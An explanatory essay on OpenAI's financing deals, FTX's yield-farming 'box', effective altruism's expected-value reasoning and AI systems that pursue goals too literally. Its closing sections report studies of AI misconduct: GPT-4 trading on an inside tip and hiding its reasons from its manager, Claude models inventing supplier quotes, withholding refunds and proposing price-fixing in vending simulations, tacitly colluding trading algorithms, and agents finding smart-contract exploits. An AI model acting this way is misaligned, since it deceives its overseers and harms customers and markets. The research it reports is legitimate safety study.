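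OpenAI's defenders pointed to the size of the nonprofit's remaining stake. Altman said that the nonprofit could become the best-resourced in the world if OpenAI did well. Aidan McLaughlin, who works at OpenAI, said that its stake was worth only slightly less than all of Anthropic. Neither man addressed whether 26% was a fair price for what the nonprofit already had. The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted the terms, which Mowshowitz found deeply disappointing.

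A better defense of the swap is that stock pays the nonprofit something even if OpenAI is only fairly successful, which the old claim mostly did not. If total profits were $157 billion, the nonprofit's 26% would come to about $41 billion, compared with less than $3 billion under the waterfall. With Levine's illustrative cap, the nonprofit gains from the swap if lifetime profits stay below about $360 billion and loses if they go higher. A higher cap for Microsoft would raise that threshold. But investors were already valuing OpenAI as if it would earn more than $360 billion, and OpenAI had always predicted far more, so it is in a poor position to use this defense.

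The usual justification for lifting the caps was that new investors wanted ordinary shares. Mowshowitz accepts that this might be true of new investors, but sees no reason to lift the caps on old investments for nothing in return. He also doubts that investors who bought in at a valuation under $200 billion would have demanded refunds when the company was worth $500 billion. That seems right on price alone, but the investors also had a contractual deadline to bargain with.

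### Asking the AI for money

When OpenAI first sold these claims on its profits, it had no plan for earning any. *OpenAI Has a Business Plan* (Levine, 2025) quotes a 2019 interview in which Altman said that the company had never made any revenue and had "no idea" how it might. He said it had made investors "a soft promise" that once it had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find them a return. The audience laughed, and Levine summarizes the plan as "We will create God and then ask it for money," a line he repeats in *OpenAI Will Own Some Users* (December 1, 2025).

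Levine then considers what the machine would answer. In October, when OpenAI was apparently getting into advertising, shopping links and porn, he had joked that a model trained on the internet would suggest those businesses. His more serious answer is that a superintelligence would make money in every way that people do. It would discover the best drugs, do the best audits and run a pest-control company with perfect scheduling, though it would need humans to kill the bugs. But it might be good at business before anyone would let it sign a contract, and exterminators might not want to work for a robot. Its owner would therefore have to start or buy ordinary companies and use the AI to improve them, much as a private equity firm tries to improve the companies it buys.

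Levine used this to introduce a real deal, in which OpenAI took a stake in Thrive Holdings, a company that buys accounting and IT firms and tries to transform them with AI. Thrive Capital, one of OpenAI's biggest investors, had set up Thrive Holdings. Levine thought the stake could work as a hedge, because if most of the value of AI goes to the companies that use it, OpenAI would own a share of some of those companies.

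None of this pays for chips now. Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Keeps Doing Deals*, his column of October 13, describes the essence of finance as "time travel." Someone who will sell widgets in the future can borrow today to build the widget factory. The bank employs people who understand widgets, so it can estimate the profits, decide how much debt the factory can support and lend at about 8%. In a longer excerpt in OODA Loop's *OpenAI Keeps Doing Deals*, Levine calls tech startups an extreme version of this. The founder promises to transform human life, everyone presumes that this will somehow make money, and investors pay today. The analogy explains why OpenAI needs outside money better than it explains how much anyone should provide, because nobody can model omniscient robots the way a bank models a widget factory.

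### Paying for chips with the chipmaker's shares

Altman has said that much progress comes when people "innovate on the financial model", according to The New York Times' *How OpenAI Uses Complex and Circular Deals to Fuel Its Multibillion-Dollar Rise* (2025). The circular deal, in which a supplier or investor funds a customer that spends the money on the funder's own products, got the most attention. In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI installed enough Nvidia chips to draw 10 gigawatts of power. The analyst Benedict Evans called this vendor finance in his newsletter of October 12 (Evans, 2025). The Next Platform's *Did AMD Use ChatGPT To Come Up With Its OpenAI Partnership Deal?* (2025) put Nvidia's eventual revenue from those chips at roughly $280 billion.

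OpenAI's deal with AMD, Nvidia's smaller competitor, turned this around. Nvidia was to receive its customer's stock, while AMD gave its customer its own. The terms in AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, make it possible to follow the cash and the shares:

1. On October 5, 2025, OpenAI committed to buy one gigawatt of AMD's MI450 chips, the first part of a planned six. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each until October 2030. The whole lot would cost OpenAI $1.6 million.
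2. The companies announced the deal the next day. By noon AMD's share price was up about 29%, to $213, which added about $78 billion to its market value.
3. OpenAI, or an approved third party, pays AMD cash for the chips.
4. After AMD delivers the first gigawatt, the first batch of shares vests, meaning that OpenAI earns the right to buy them. Later batches depend on further purchases, up to six gigawatts, and on rising targets for AMD's share price. The target for the last batch is $600. OpenAI also has to meet technical and commercial conditions before it can buy any batch.
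5. OpenAI pays its cent per share and can then sell the stock on the market. It can spend the proceeds on more chips, including Nvidia's.

AMD pays no cash. Its existing shareholders bear the cost because they end up with a smaller fraction of the company, and whoever buys the stock from OpenAI supplies the cash. The Next Platform estimated that OpenAI would raise about $69 billion if it sold 32 million shares a year from 2026 to 2030 while the price climbed steadily to $600. If OpenAI kept some of the shares, it might raise $50 billion, roughly the cost of building one gigawatt. It would have to find the money for the other five gigawatts elsewhere.

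Levine (2025), in *OpenAI Is Good at Deals*, imagines the negotiation, with OpenAI asking for six gigawatts of chips and AMD naming a price of $78 billion, exactly what its market value had just gained. In a passage that OODA Loop excerpted, he concedes that this is not correct "in any respect" and that the real price was probably higher, but he sees "some crude justice" in it. He reasons that the announcement would predictably make AMD more valuable, so OpenAI might as well use some of that value to subsidize its purchase. Arpu's *How OpenAI Paid for Its AMD Chips* quotes his estimate that OpenAI gets back about half of the value it created. That is roughly right, since 160 million shares at $213 are worth $34 billion.

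But AMD's market value rose because investors expected it to sell a lot of chips, and OpenAI still has to pay for those in cash. If OpenAI can't pay, AMD loses the sales, its shares probably fall and the warrant doesn't vest, so OpenAI loses the subsidy when it needs it most. The conditions protect AMD, which gives up stock only as the chips sell, but they help OpenAI much less because it can't use the shares to pay for the first gigawatt.

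The deal also depended on OpenAI's reputation at the time. OODA Loop notes that announcements with OpenAI had lifted Shopify's and Etsy's shares a week before AMD's. By February 2026, Levine was joking about announcements that frighten investors. *The AI Whateverpocalypse Trade* (Levine, 2026) opens with a business plan in which Altman releases an AI tool for some line of work, such as tax planning, then goes on financial television and smirks ruefully when the host asks whether it will put financial advisers out of business.

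More than a year after its deal with AMD, OpenAI has yet to receive any AMD shares. AMD has begun shipping the MI450, but none of the stock had vested by September 26, 2026, according to International Business Times' *The Deal With Meta & OpenAI Just Cost AMD $1.1 Billion* (2026). The $1.1 billion is a non-cash accounting charge for OpenAI's warrant and a matching one that AMD gave Meta in February. Scott (2026) adds in *AMD Warrants Could Hand OpenAI And Meta $145 Billion In Stock* that AMD did not expect either warrant to become exercisable within 60 days of November 18. AMD's shares closed at $453 on November 23, far above the $281 that The Next Platform had assumed for late 2026. At that price, OpenAI's warrant was worth $72.6 billion on paper, though the last batch of shares won't vest unless the price rises by about a third.

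OpenAI is also getting AMD chips through other companies. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD-powered capacity over six years. Under AMD's terms, purchases through approved third parties can count toward the warrant, so OpenAI can earn the shares without buying every chip itself.

### The bill in late 2026

OpenAI's valuation rose almost tenfold, from $86 billion in November 2023 to $852 billion in the spring of 2026. The company raised $122 billion that spring, in what Low (2026) describes as the largest funding round in Silicon Valley's history.

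OpenAI's revenue does not cover its costs. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, so OpenAI was spending about two dollars for every dollar it took in. At that pace, operating losses would use up the $122 billion in under three years. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) put annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months, although OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. The spring valuation is about 17 times that revenue.

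A price like this makes sense only if OpenAI eventually earns very large profits and keeps them. Levine's December 2025 column suggests it might not, because the leading AI companies may have converged on similar models. Customers might then choose the cheapest model, or the one whose salesperson entertained them best. Competition would pass most of the value on to the businesses that use AI, and OpenAI's investors could lose money even if they were right about the technology.

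More of those investors are now individuals. Levine's column *OpenAI Is Almost Public*, from around the start of April, says that private markets have replaced public ones for the very largest fundraisings, according to a *Reader Digest* summary by rohitkaulcoder (2026). OpenAI raised more than $3 billion of the $122 billion from wealthy people through their banks. It also arranged for several of ARK Invest's exchange-traded funds to hold its shares, and anyone with a brokerage account can buy those funds. ARK's $6 billion flagship fund was to have about 3% of its money in OpenAI.

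## Goals pursued too literally: FTX, effective altruism and AI traders

AMD's shares rose on its deal with OpenAI because investors expected it to sell more chips. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, described, by contrast, an investment that could rise in value without anyone selling anything useful. He and Levine were guests on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, in an episode that Life Itself's *Notes on Sam Bankman-Fried interview with Matt Levine on Bloomberg* dates to April 25, less than seven months before FTX failed. Levine asked for an intuitive explanation of yield farming, in which traders earn high returns by depositing or lending crypto tokens.

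### The box

In the transcript in Bloomberg's *Sam Bankman-Fried Described Yield Farming and Left Matt Levine Stunned*, Bankman-Fried started his explanation with a box that does nothing. People put tokens into the box, receive an IOU and can take their tokens out later. The company behind the box then issues its own token, X, and gives some away each day to whoever has money in the box. Holders of X can vote on what to do with any proceeds, though there is no particular reason to expect any. Levine interrupted to say that "from first principles" X should be worth zero. Bankman-Fried called that completely reasonable, but claimed that in practice the market would value all the X tokens at about $20 million.

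At that price, if the box holds $100 million and the company gives away $16 million of X a year, depositors earn 16%. Traders like this and put in another $100 million. Other people see $200 million in the box, conclude that it must be valuable and bid the X tokens up to $130 million. The same giveaway is now worth $104 million a year, or 52% of the money in the box (Bankman-Fried said 60%), so another $300 million comes in. He said that "it goes to infinity" and everyone makes money.

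Levine, who considered himself fairly cynical, said Bankman-Fried's description was much more cynical than his own would have been. He summed it up as "I'm in the Ponzi business and it's pretty good." A Ponzi scheme pays its early investors with later investors' money. Bankman-Fried conceded that this view had a "depressing amount of validity". He added that if everyone values the tokens at $1 billion, a holder can pledge them for a loan of real dollars and never pay it back, leaving the lender with the tokens.

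Levine wanted to know how long this could last. In the full transcript, Odd Lots' *Sam Bankman-Fried and Matt Levine on How to Make Money in Crypto*, he distinguished the box, which people want only for its yield, from Bitcoin, which many people accept as a store of value. Bankman-Fried agreed that many boxes end up as "yesterday's lame box", but said the biggest had real products, such as exchanges and lending services. He compared them to food-delivery startups that lose money on every order while investors keep funding them. But the box in his example has nothing to charge for, so it can't raise prices after outlasting its competitors, as a delivery company can.

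### Magic beans

Bankman-Fried was describing other people's tokens, so the conversation did not show that anything was wrong at FTX. The balance sheet that FTX sent to potential rescuers in November 2022, days before it filed for bankruptcy, was much better evidence of trouble. Levine (2022) discussed it in *FTX's Balance Sheet Was Bad*, under the heading "The box". He reasoned that if a company begs for a bailout and everyone who sees its balance sheet declines, the balance sheet is obviously bad, but how bad can vary.

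Levine imagined a company that owes $16 billion in dollars. He considered it fine for the company to hold $16 billion of liquid dollar assets, incredibly risky but understandable to hold Bitcoin, and very bad to hold magic beans it had bought for $16 billion. He responded "WHAT?" to the last case, in which the company had invented the magic beans itself and acquired them for nothing.

FTX's assets included $2.2 billion of Serum, one of several tokens that, as Fortune (2022) put it, the exchange had conjured out of thin air. To repay customers, FTX would have had to sell the Serum. Selling that much of a thinly traded token would push down its price, and FTX's failure would also give buyers a reason to avoid a token tied to it. The $2.2 billion was therefore likely to disappear just when customers asked for their money. FTX also listed a $500 million stake in Anthropic, which could be worth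 something whether or not FTX survived, although FTX could not have sold it quickly.

Another entry was labeled "hidden poorly internally labeled account". Today in Tabs quotes Levine's warning that if you add this to ordinary numbers or subtract it from them, the result "is not a number; it is prison." Levine acknowledged in 2024 that the bankruptcy eventually recovered most of the customers' money. The recovery doesn't excuse the balance sheet, because an exchange has to pay its customers when they ask.

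### Where to stop multiplying

Bankman-Fried said he was making money to give it away. In *FTX Does Some Effective Altruism*, Levine (2026) recalls once telling him, in effect, that FTX took money from people who would only waste it and gave it to good causes. Levine had assumed that FTX earned its money honestly, from gamblers' fees, but after the collapse he thought his remark might not have been cynical enough.

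Effective altruists often compare projects by expected value, and so did Bankman-Fried. On Odd Lots, he guessed that a few trillion dollars of institutional money would raise crypto prices tenfold. If the chance of that was at least 10%, it could justify current prices even if crypto was otherwise worthless, because a 10% chance of ten times the current price has an expected value equal to that price. He added that this didn't make a rise likely. Someone spending only on himself has little use for a second $10 billion, but a charity might do nearly as much good with the second as with the first. Bankman-Fried thought the world could use at least $100 billion before good things to fund started to run out. That gave him a reason to accept risks that would be foolish for an ordinary rich person, though even by his account the reason weakens as the sums get larger.

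In his column of November 29, 2023, Levine described a general puzzle raised by this way of thinking. Suppose one project has a 90% chance of doing 100 units of good, another a 30% chance of doing 500, and a third a 5% chance of doing 5,000. Their expected values (probability times payoff) are 90, 150 and 250, so the third project ranks highest, although it fails 19 times out of 20. A project with a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing a million units would have an expected value of 1,000 and beat all three. Levine saw "no obvious place to cut off the causal chain", meaning that a donor can always find a more indirect project with a larger possible payoff.

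His other example was carbon credits, which people can earn by planting trees or by not cutting them down. Opportunities to do either are limited, so somebody seeks credits for discouraging kangaroos from eating trees on arid rangeland. Many things make trees slightly more likely to grow, and a person could claim credits for any of them.

The ranking depends on the estimates, which are usually least reliable for long shots. If the third project's real chance of success is below 1.8%, it falls behind the safe one. Charities can count the mosquito nets they hand out, and researchers can measure what happens to malaria. But nobody has a record of similar cases that would show whether a project has a 5% or a 1% chance of preventing human extinction. One option is therefore to stop where there is no more evidence to support the estimates. GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, does something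 like this. It looks for evidence that a program works and has long warned people not to take its expected-value calculations literally.

Levine called his own story somewhat exaggerated. He noted that much of effective altruism is still about saving lives in poor countries and that, for all he knew, its supporters were right about AI and extinction. He also linked to a defense of the movement by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that it had saved hundreds of thousands of lives and that people should not judge it mainly by Bankman-Fried.

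The writer Freddie deBoer called this a shell game, arguing that everyone supports effective charity and only the movement's stranger causes distinguish it. Alexander (2023), in *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, replied that very few people give away a fixed part of their income after seriously working out where it would do the most good. He says that the people he asks who complain about AI spending almost never donate to mosquito nets. He also says that serious calculations favor preventing extinction under a lot of assumptions, and that anyone who has not felt tempted by that conclusion has not tried the analysis.

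This is a good answer to deBoer, but it partly supports Levine's point, since he was describing that temptation. Many people who worry about AI put the chance of disaster at 10% or more, so they would object that they aren't chasing tiny probabilities. But a donor needs to know how much a particular gift reduces that chance, and the reduction could be tiny even if the danger is large. In practice, some of Alexander's friends spend ten hours on a spreadsheet, give up and donate to both causes.

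Levine decided in 2024 that FTX could not quite be explained the same way, as a terrible bet that somebody had calculated was worth making for the sake of the poor. He imagined a plan to build a crypto casino, steal the money and spend it on mosquito nets, but FTX did not seem to have spent much customer money on the world's poorest people.

### Paper clips and bank accounts

The best-known story about an AI that takes a goal too literally is the paperclip maximizer, which Yockey credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Why The Paper Clip Problem?*. In the story, a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paper clips uses up every available resource, including people, and it needn't hate anyone to do so. *Squiggle Maximizer*, an encyclopedia entry on the idea, stresses that competent designers with no malice could still build such a machine, because a goal that sounds harmless leaves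 out nearly everything else people value.

Levine mostly uses the paperclip maximizer as a joke. In November 2023 he suggested that Altman might turn OpenAI's old directors into paper clips. He has also applied the idea to Facebook, whose algorithm maximizes engagement and so shows people a lot of vicious, polarizing posts, because those turn out to be engaging. He admitted that this probably exaggerates what the algorithm does and puts too little blame on its users.

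Levine examines the problem more closely in the same November 2023 column, using bank scandals. Many scandals happen because a bank pressures its employees to make money, which is hard, so some take bad risks, cheat customers or report profits that don't exist. Levine was more interested in cases where the bank sets a proxy goal, a measurable target that employees can meet without achieving what the bank really wants.

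Wells Fargo wanted more revenue and more loyal customers. It thought customers with several of its products would provide both, so it rewarded bankers for selling extra products. Selling them was hard, and it was much easier to sign customers up for a credit card or online banking without asking them. The bank's employees opened millions of fake accounts, which mostly made no money because customers didn't know about them and never used them. Levine found the same pattern in the bank's hiring. It told managers to interview a woman or a person of color for open positions, and some held these interviews after they had already chosen someone else.

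The parallel with the paperclip maximizer fails because the Wells Fargo bankers knew that the purpose of a bank was not to open accounts for people who had not asked for them. They cared about their pay and their jobs, and would presumably have stopped if the bank had dropped the target. The imaginary machine's only goal is to make paper clips, so it would have no reason to stop even if it understood that its designers wanted something different. A bank can fix its incentives or discipline its staff, but the machine's designers would have to get its goal right or keep the power to shut it down.

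### Stressed robots

That column opened with an experiment in which an AI behaved more like a banker. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a simulated job managing a stock portfolio. Its manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter. The model looked for safe trades and found none, and a colleague forecast a market downturn. Then another employee sent the model an inside tip and made clear that management would not approve of trading on it. GPT-4 traded on the tip and hid its real reasons from the manager. The researchers believed this was the first demonstration of a model trained to be honest strategically deceiving its users in a realistic situation without being told to.

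Levine called this "a very human form of AI misalignment". Some people at SAC Capital, a hedge fund with a famous insider-trading scandal, had also given in to such pressure. He was slightly disappointed that GPT-4 simply bought the stock, when a cunning intelligence might have bought shares in a related company. He also liked the idea that machines infinitely smarter than people might decide the best form of evil was "some light securities fraud", buy yachts and leave humanity alone.

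GPT-4 was pursuing the goal it was given, to make money, but it ignored a limit on how to make it. That limit is subtle for any trader, because a trader's job is to find out things that other people don't know. In *Insider Trading on War*, Levine (2026) repeats his rule that insider trading is about theft, not fairness. The offense is using information that belongs to someone else, so a trading system has to check where a tip came from as well as whether it is true. In *Artificial Insider*, Manabat (2026) argues that AI systems lack people's moral and social restraints, and that the law can't punish them as it punishes people.

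Newer models have behaved similarly when running a business. Andon Labs, an AI safety company, has them manage simulated vending machines, sometimes in competition with each other. In an early run, according to TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund for an expired Snickers bar, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". When a competitor ran out of Kit Kats, Claude raised its Kit Kat price by 75%.

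Claude Opus 5 went further in July 2026. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model invented competitors' quotes to get better prices from suppliers and broke 11 pricing truces, compared with two for OpenAI's model and one for Moonshot AI's Kimi. It recognized that price-fixing might break American antitrust law but later proposed similar schemes anyway. In one run, it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money because there was no clear penalty.

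This is closer to Wells Fargo than to the paper clips, since the model had identified the rule it was about to break. It isn't clear that cheating made it more money than its rivals. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) says Opus 5 won with a record profit of $11,182, but TechRepublic says OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won. TechRepublic also says GPT-5.6 Sol paid out $655 in refunds, while Opus 5 paid $8.54. Either way, there was much more money to be made honestly. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year in the standard version of the test.

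Trading programs can also act like a cartel without understanding any rules. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, describes simple learning algorithms trading in a simulated market. When random trading did not obscure prices too much, the algorithms learned to hold back, and to stop holding back when price movements triggered it. A trader that traded more aggressively would move the price and lose the benefit of the others' restraint. This could not work in noisier markets, but other algorithms still settled into habits based on their own limited experience. Fortune (2025) explains that the bots kept trading conservatively because they were all making money.

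Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement, because the researchers say there was no agreement, communication or intent. He is right about the word, but other traders could still get worse prices. The lack of an agreement also makes the problem harder for regulators, who would find no incriminating emails.

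An AI told to make money might also steal it. In *AI Can Steal Crypto Now*, Levine (2025) returned to his column from the day before, about OpenAI asking a superintelligence for a business plan, and said he had missed the best answer, "steal everyone's crypto." He was discussing a test in which Xiao, Killian and colleagues had AI agents attack copies of smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Three models found attacks worth $4.6 million in total on contracts that real thieves had exploited after the models' training data ended. Because the researchers had asked for attacks, the test measured the models' ability to steal but not their willingness.

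### Robots at work

Most people who use AI in finance just want it to pick stocks or make slides. Levine's *ChatGPT Can't Pick the Stocks* (2026) describes two ways to trade with it. You can train a model on historical prices and buy what it predicts will go up, which is roughly what a quantitative hedge fund does. Or you can subscribe to ChatGPT, tell it that it is a brilliant portfolio manager and ask it which stocks will go up. The second method has not done well in public contests between chatbots, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Why AI Bots Aren't Ready to Replace Your Fund Manager* (2026), though most contests have been too short and noisy to prove much.

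An experiment by the investment firm Elm Wealth (2026) found a more specific weakness in how much the models bet. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and you can bet on it at even odds. Betting everything on every flip gives the highest expected value, about 6.2 times your money after ten flips, but you have a 99.4% chance of ending up with nothing. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow over many bets, you would stake 20% of your money each time. All four models used this rule well in a coin-flipping game, but Grok and Gemini staked far too much when they bet on stocks and bonds. Grok would have turned $1 million into $1.27 million on average if it had cut every bet by 60%, and Gemini would have needed to cut its bets by 90% to make even a small profit.

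Levine has been more optimistic about AI as a junior banker. *Robots Make Good Junior Analysts* (Levine, December 2023) suggested that language models were "extremely good at being mediocre" at many white-collar jobs. They could quickly and cheaply give a sensible and probably correct answer to an accounting or tax question, which is about what a bank expects from a new graduate. By October 2025 OpenAI was trying to improve on this. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Looks to Replace the Drudgery of Junior Bankers’ Workload* (2025) reported that the company was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models.

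Banks were already using such tools by May 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic had released agents to review balance sheets and draft pitch decks, and that Rogo, a $2 billion startup, was automating much of the junior work at firms including Lazard and Jefferies. One banker said that even if OpenAI made something better, Rogo was already part of how people at the firm worked.
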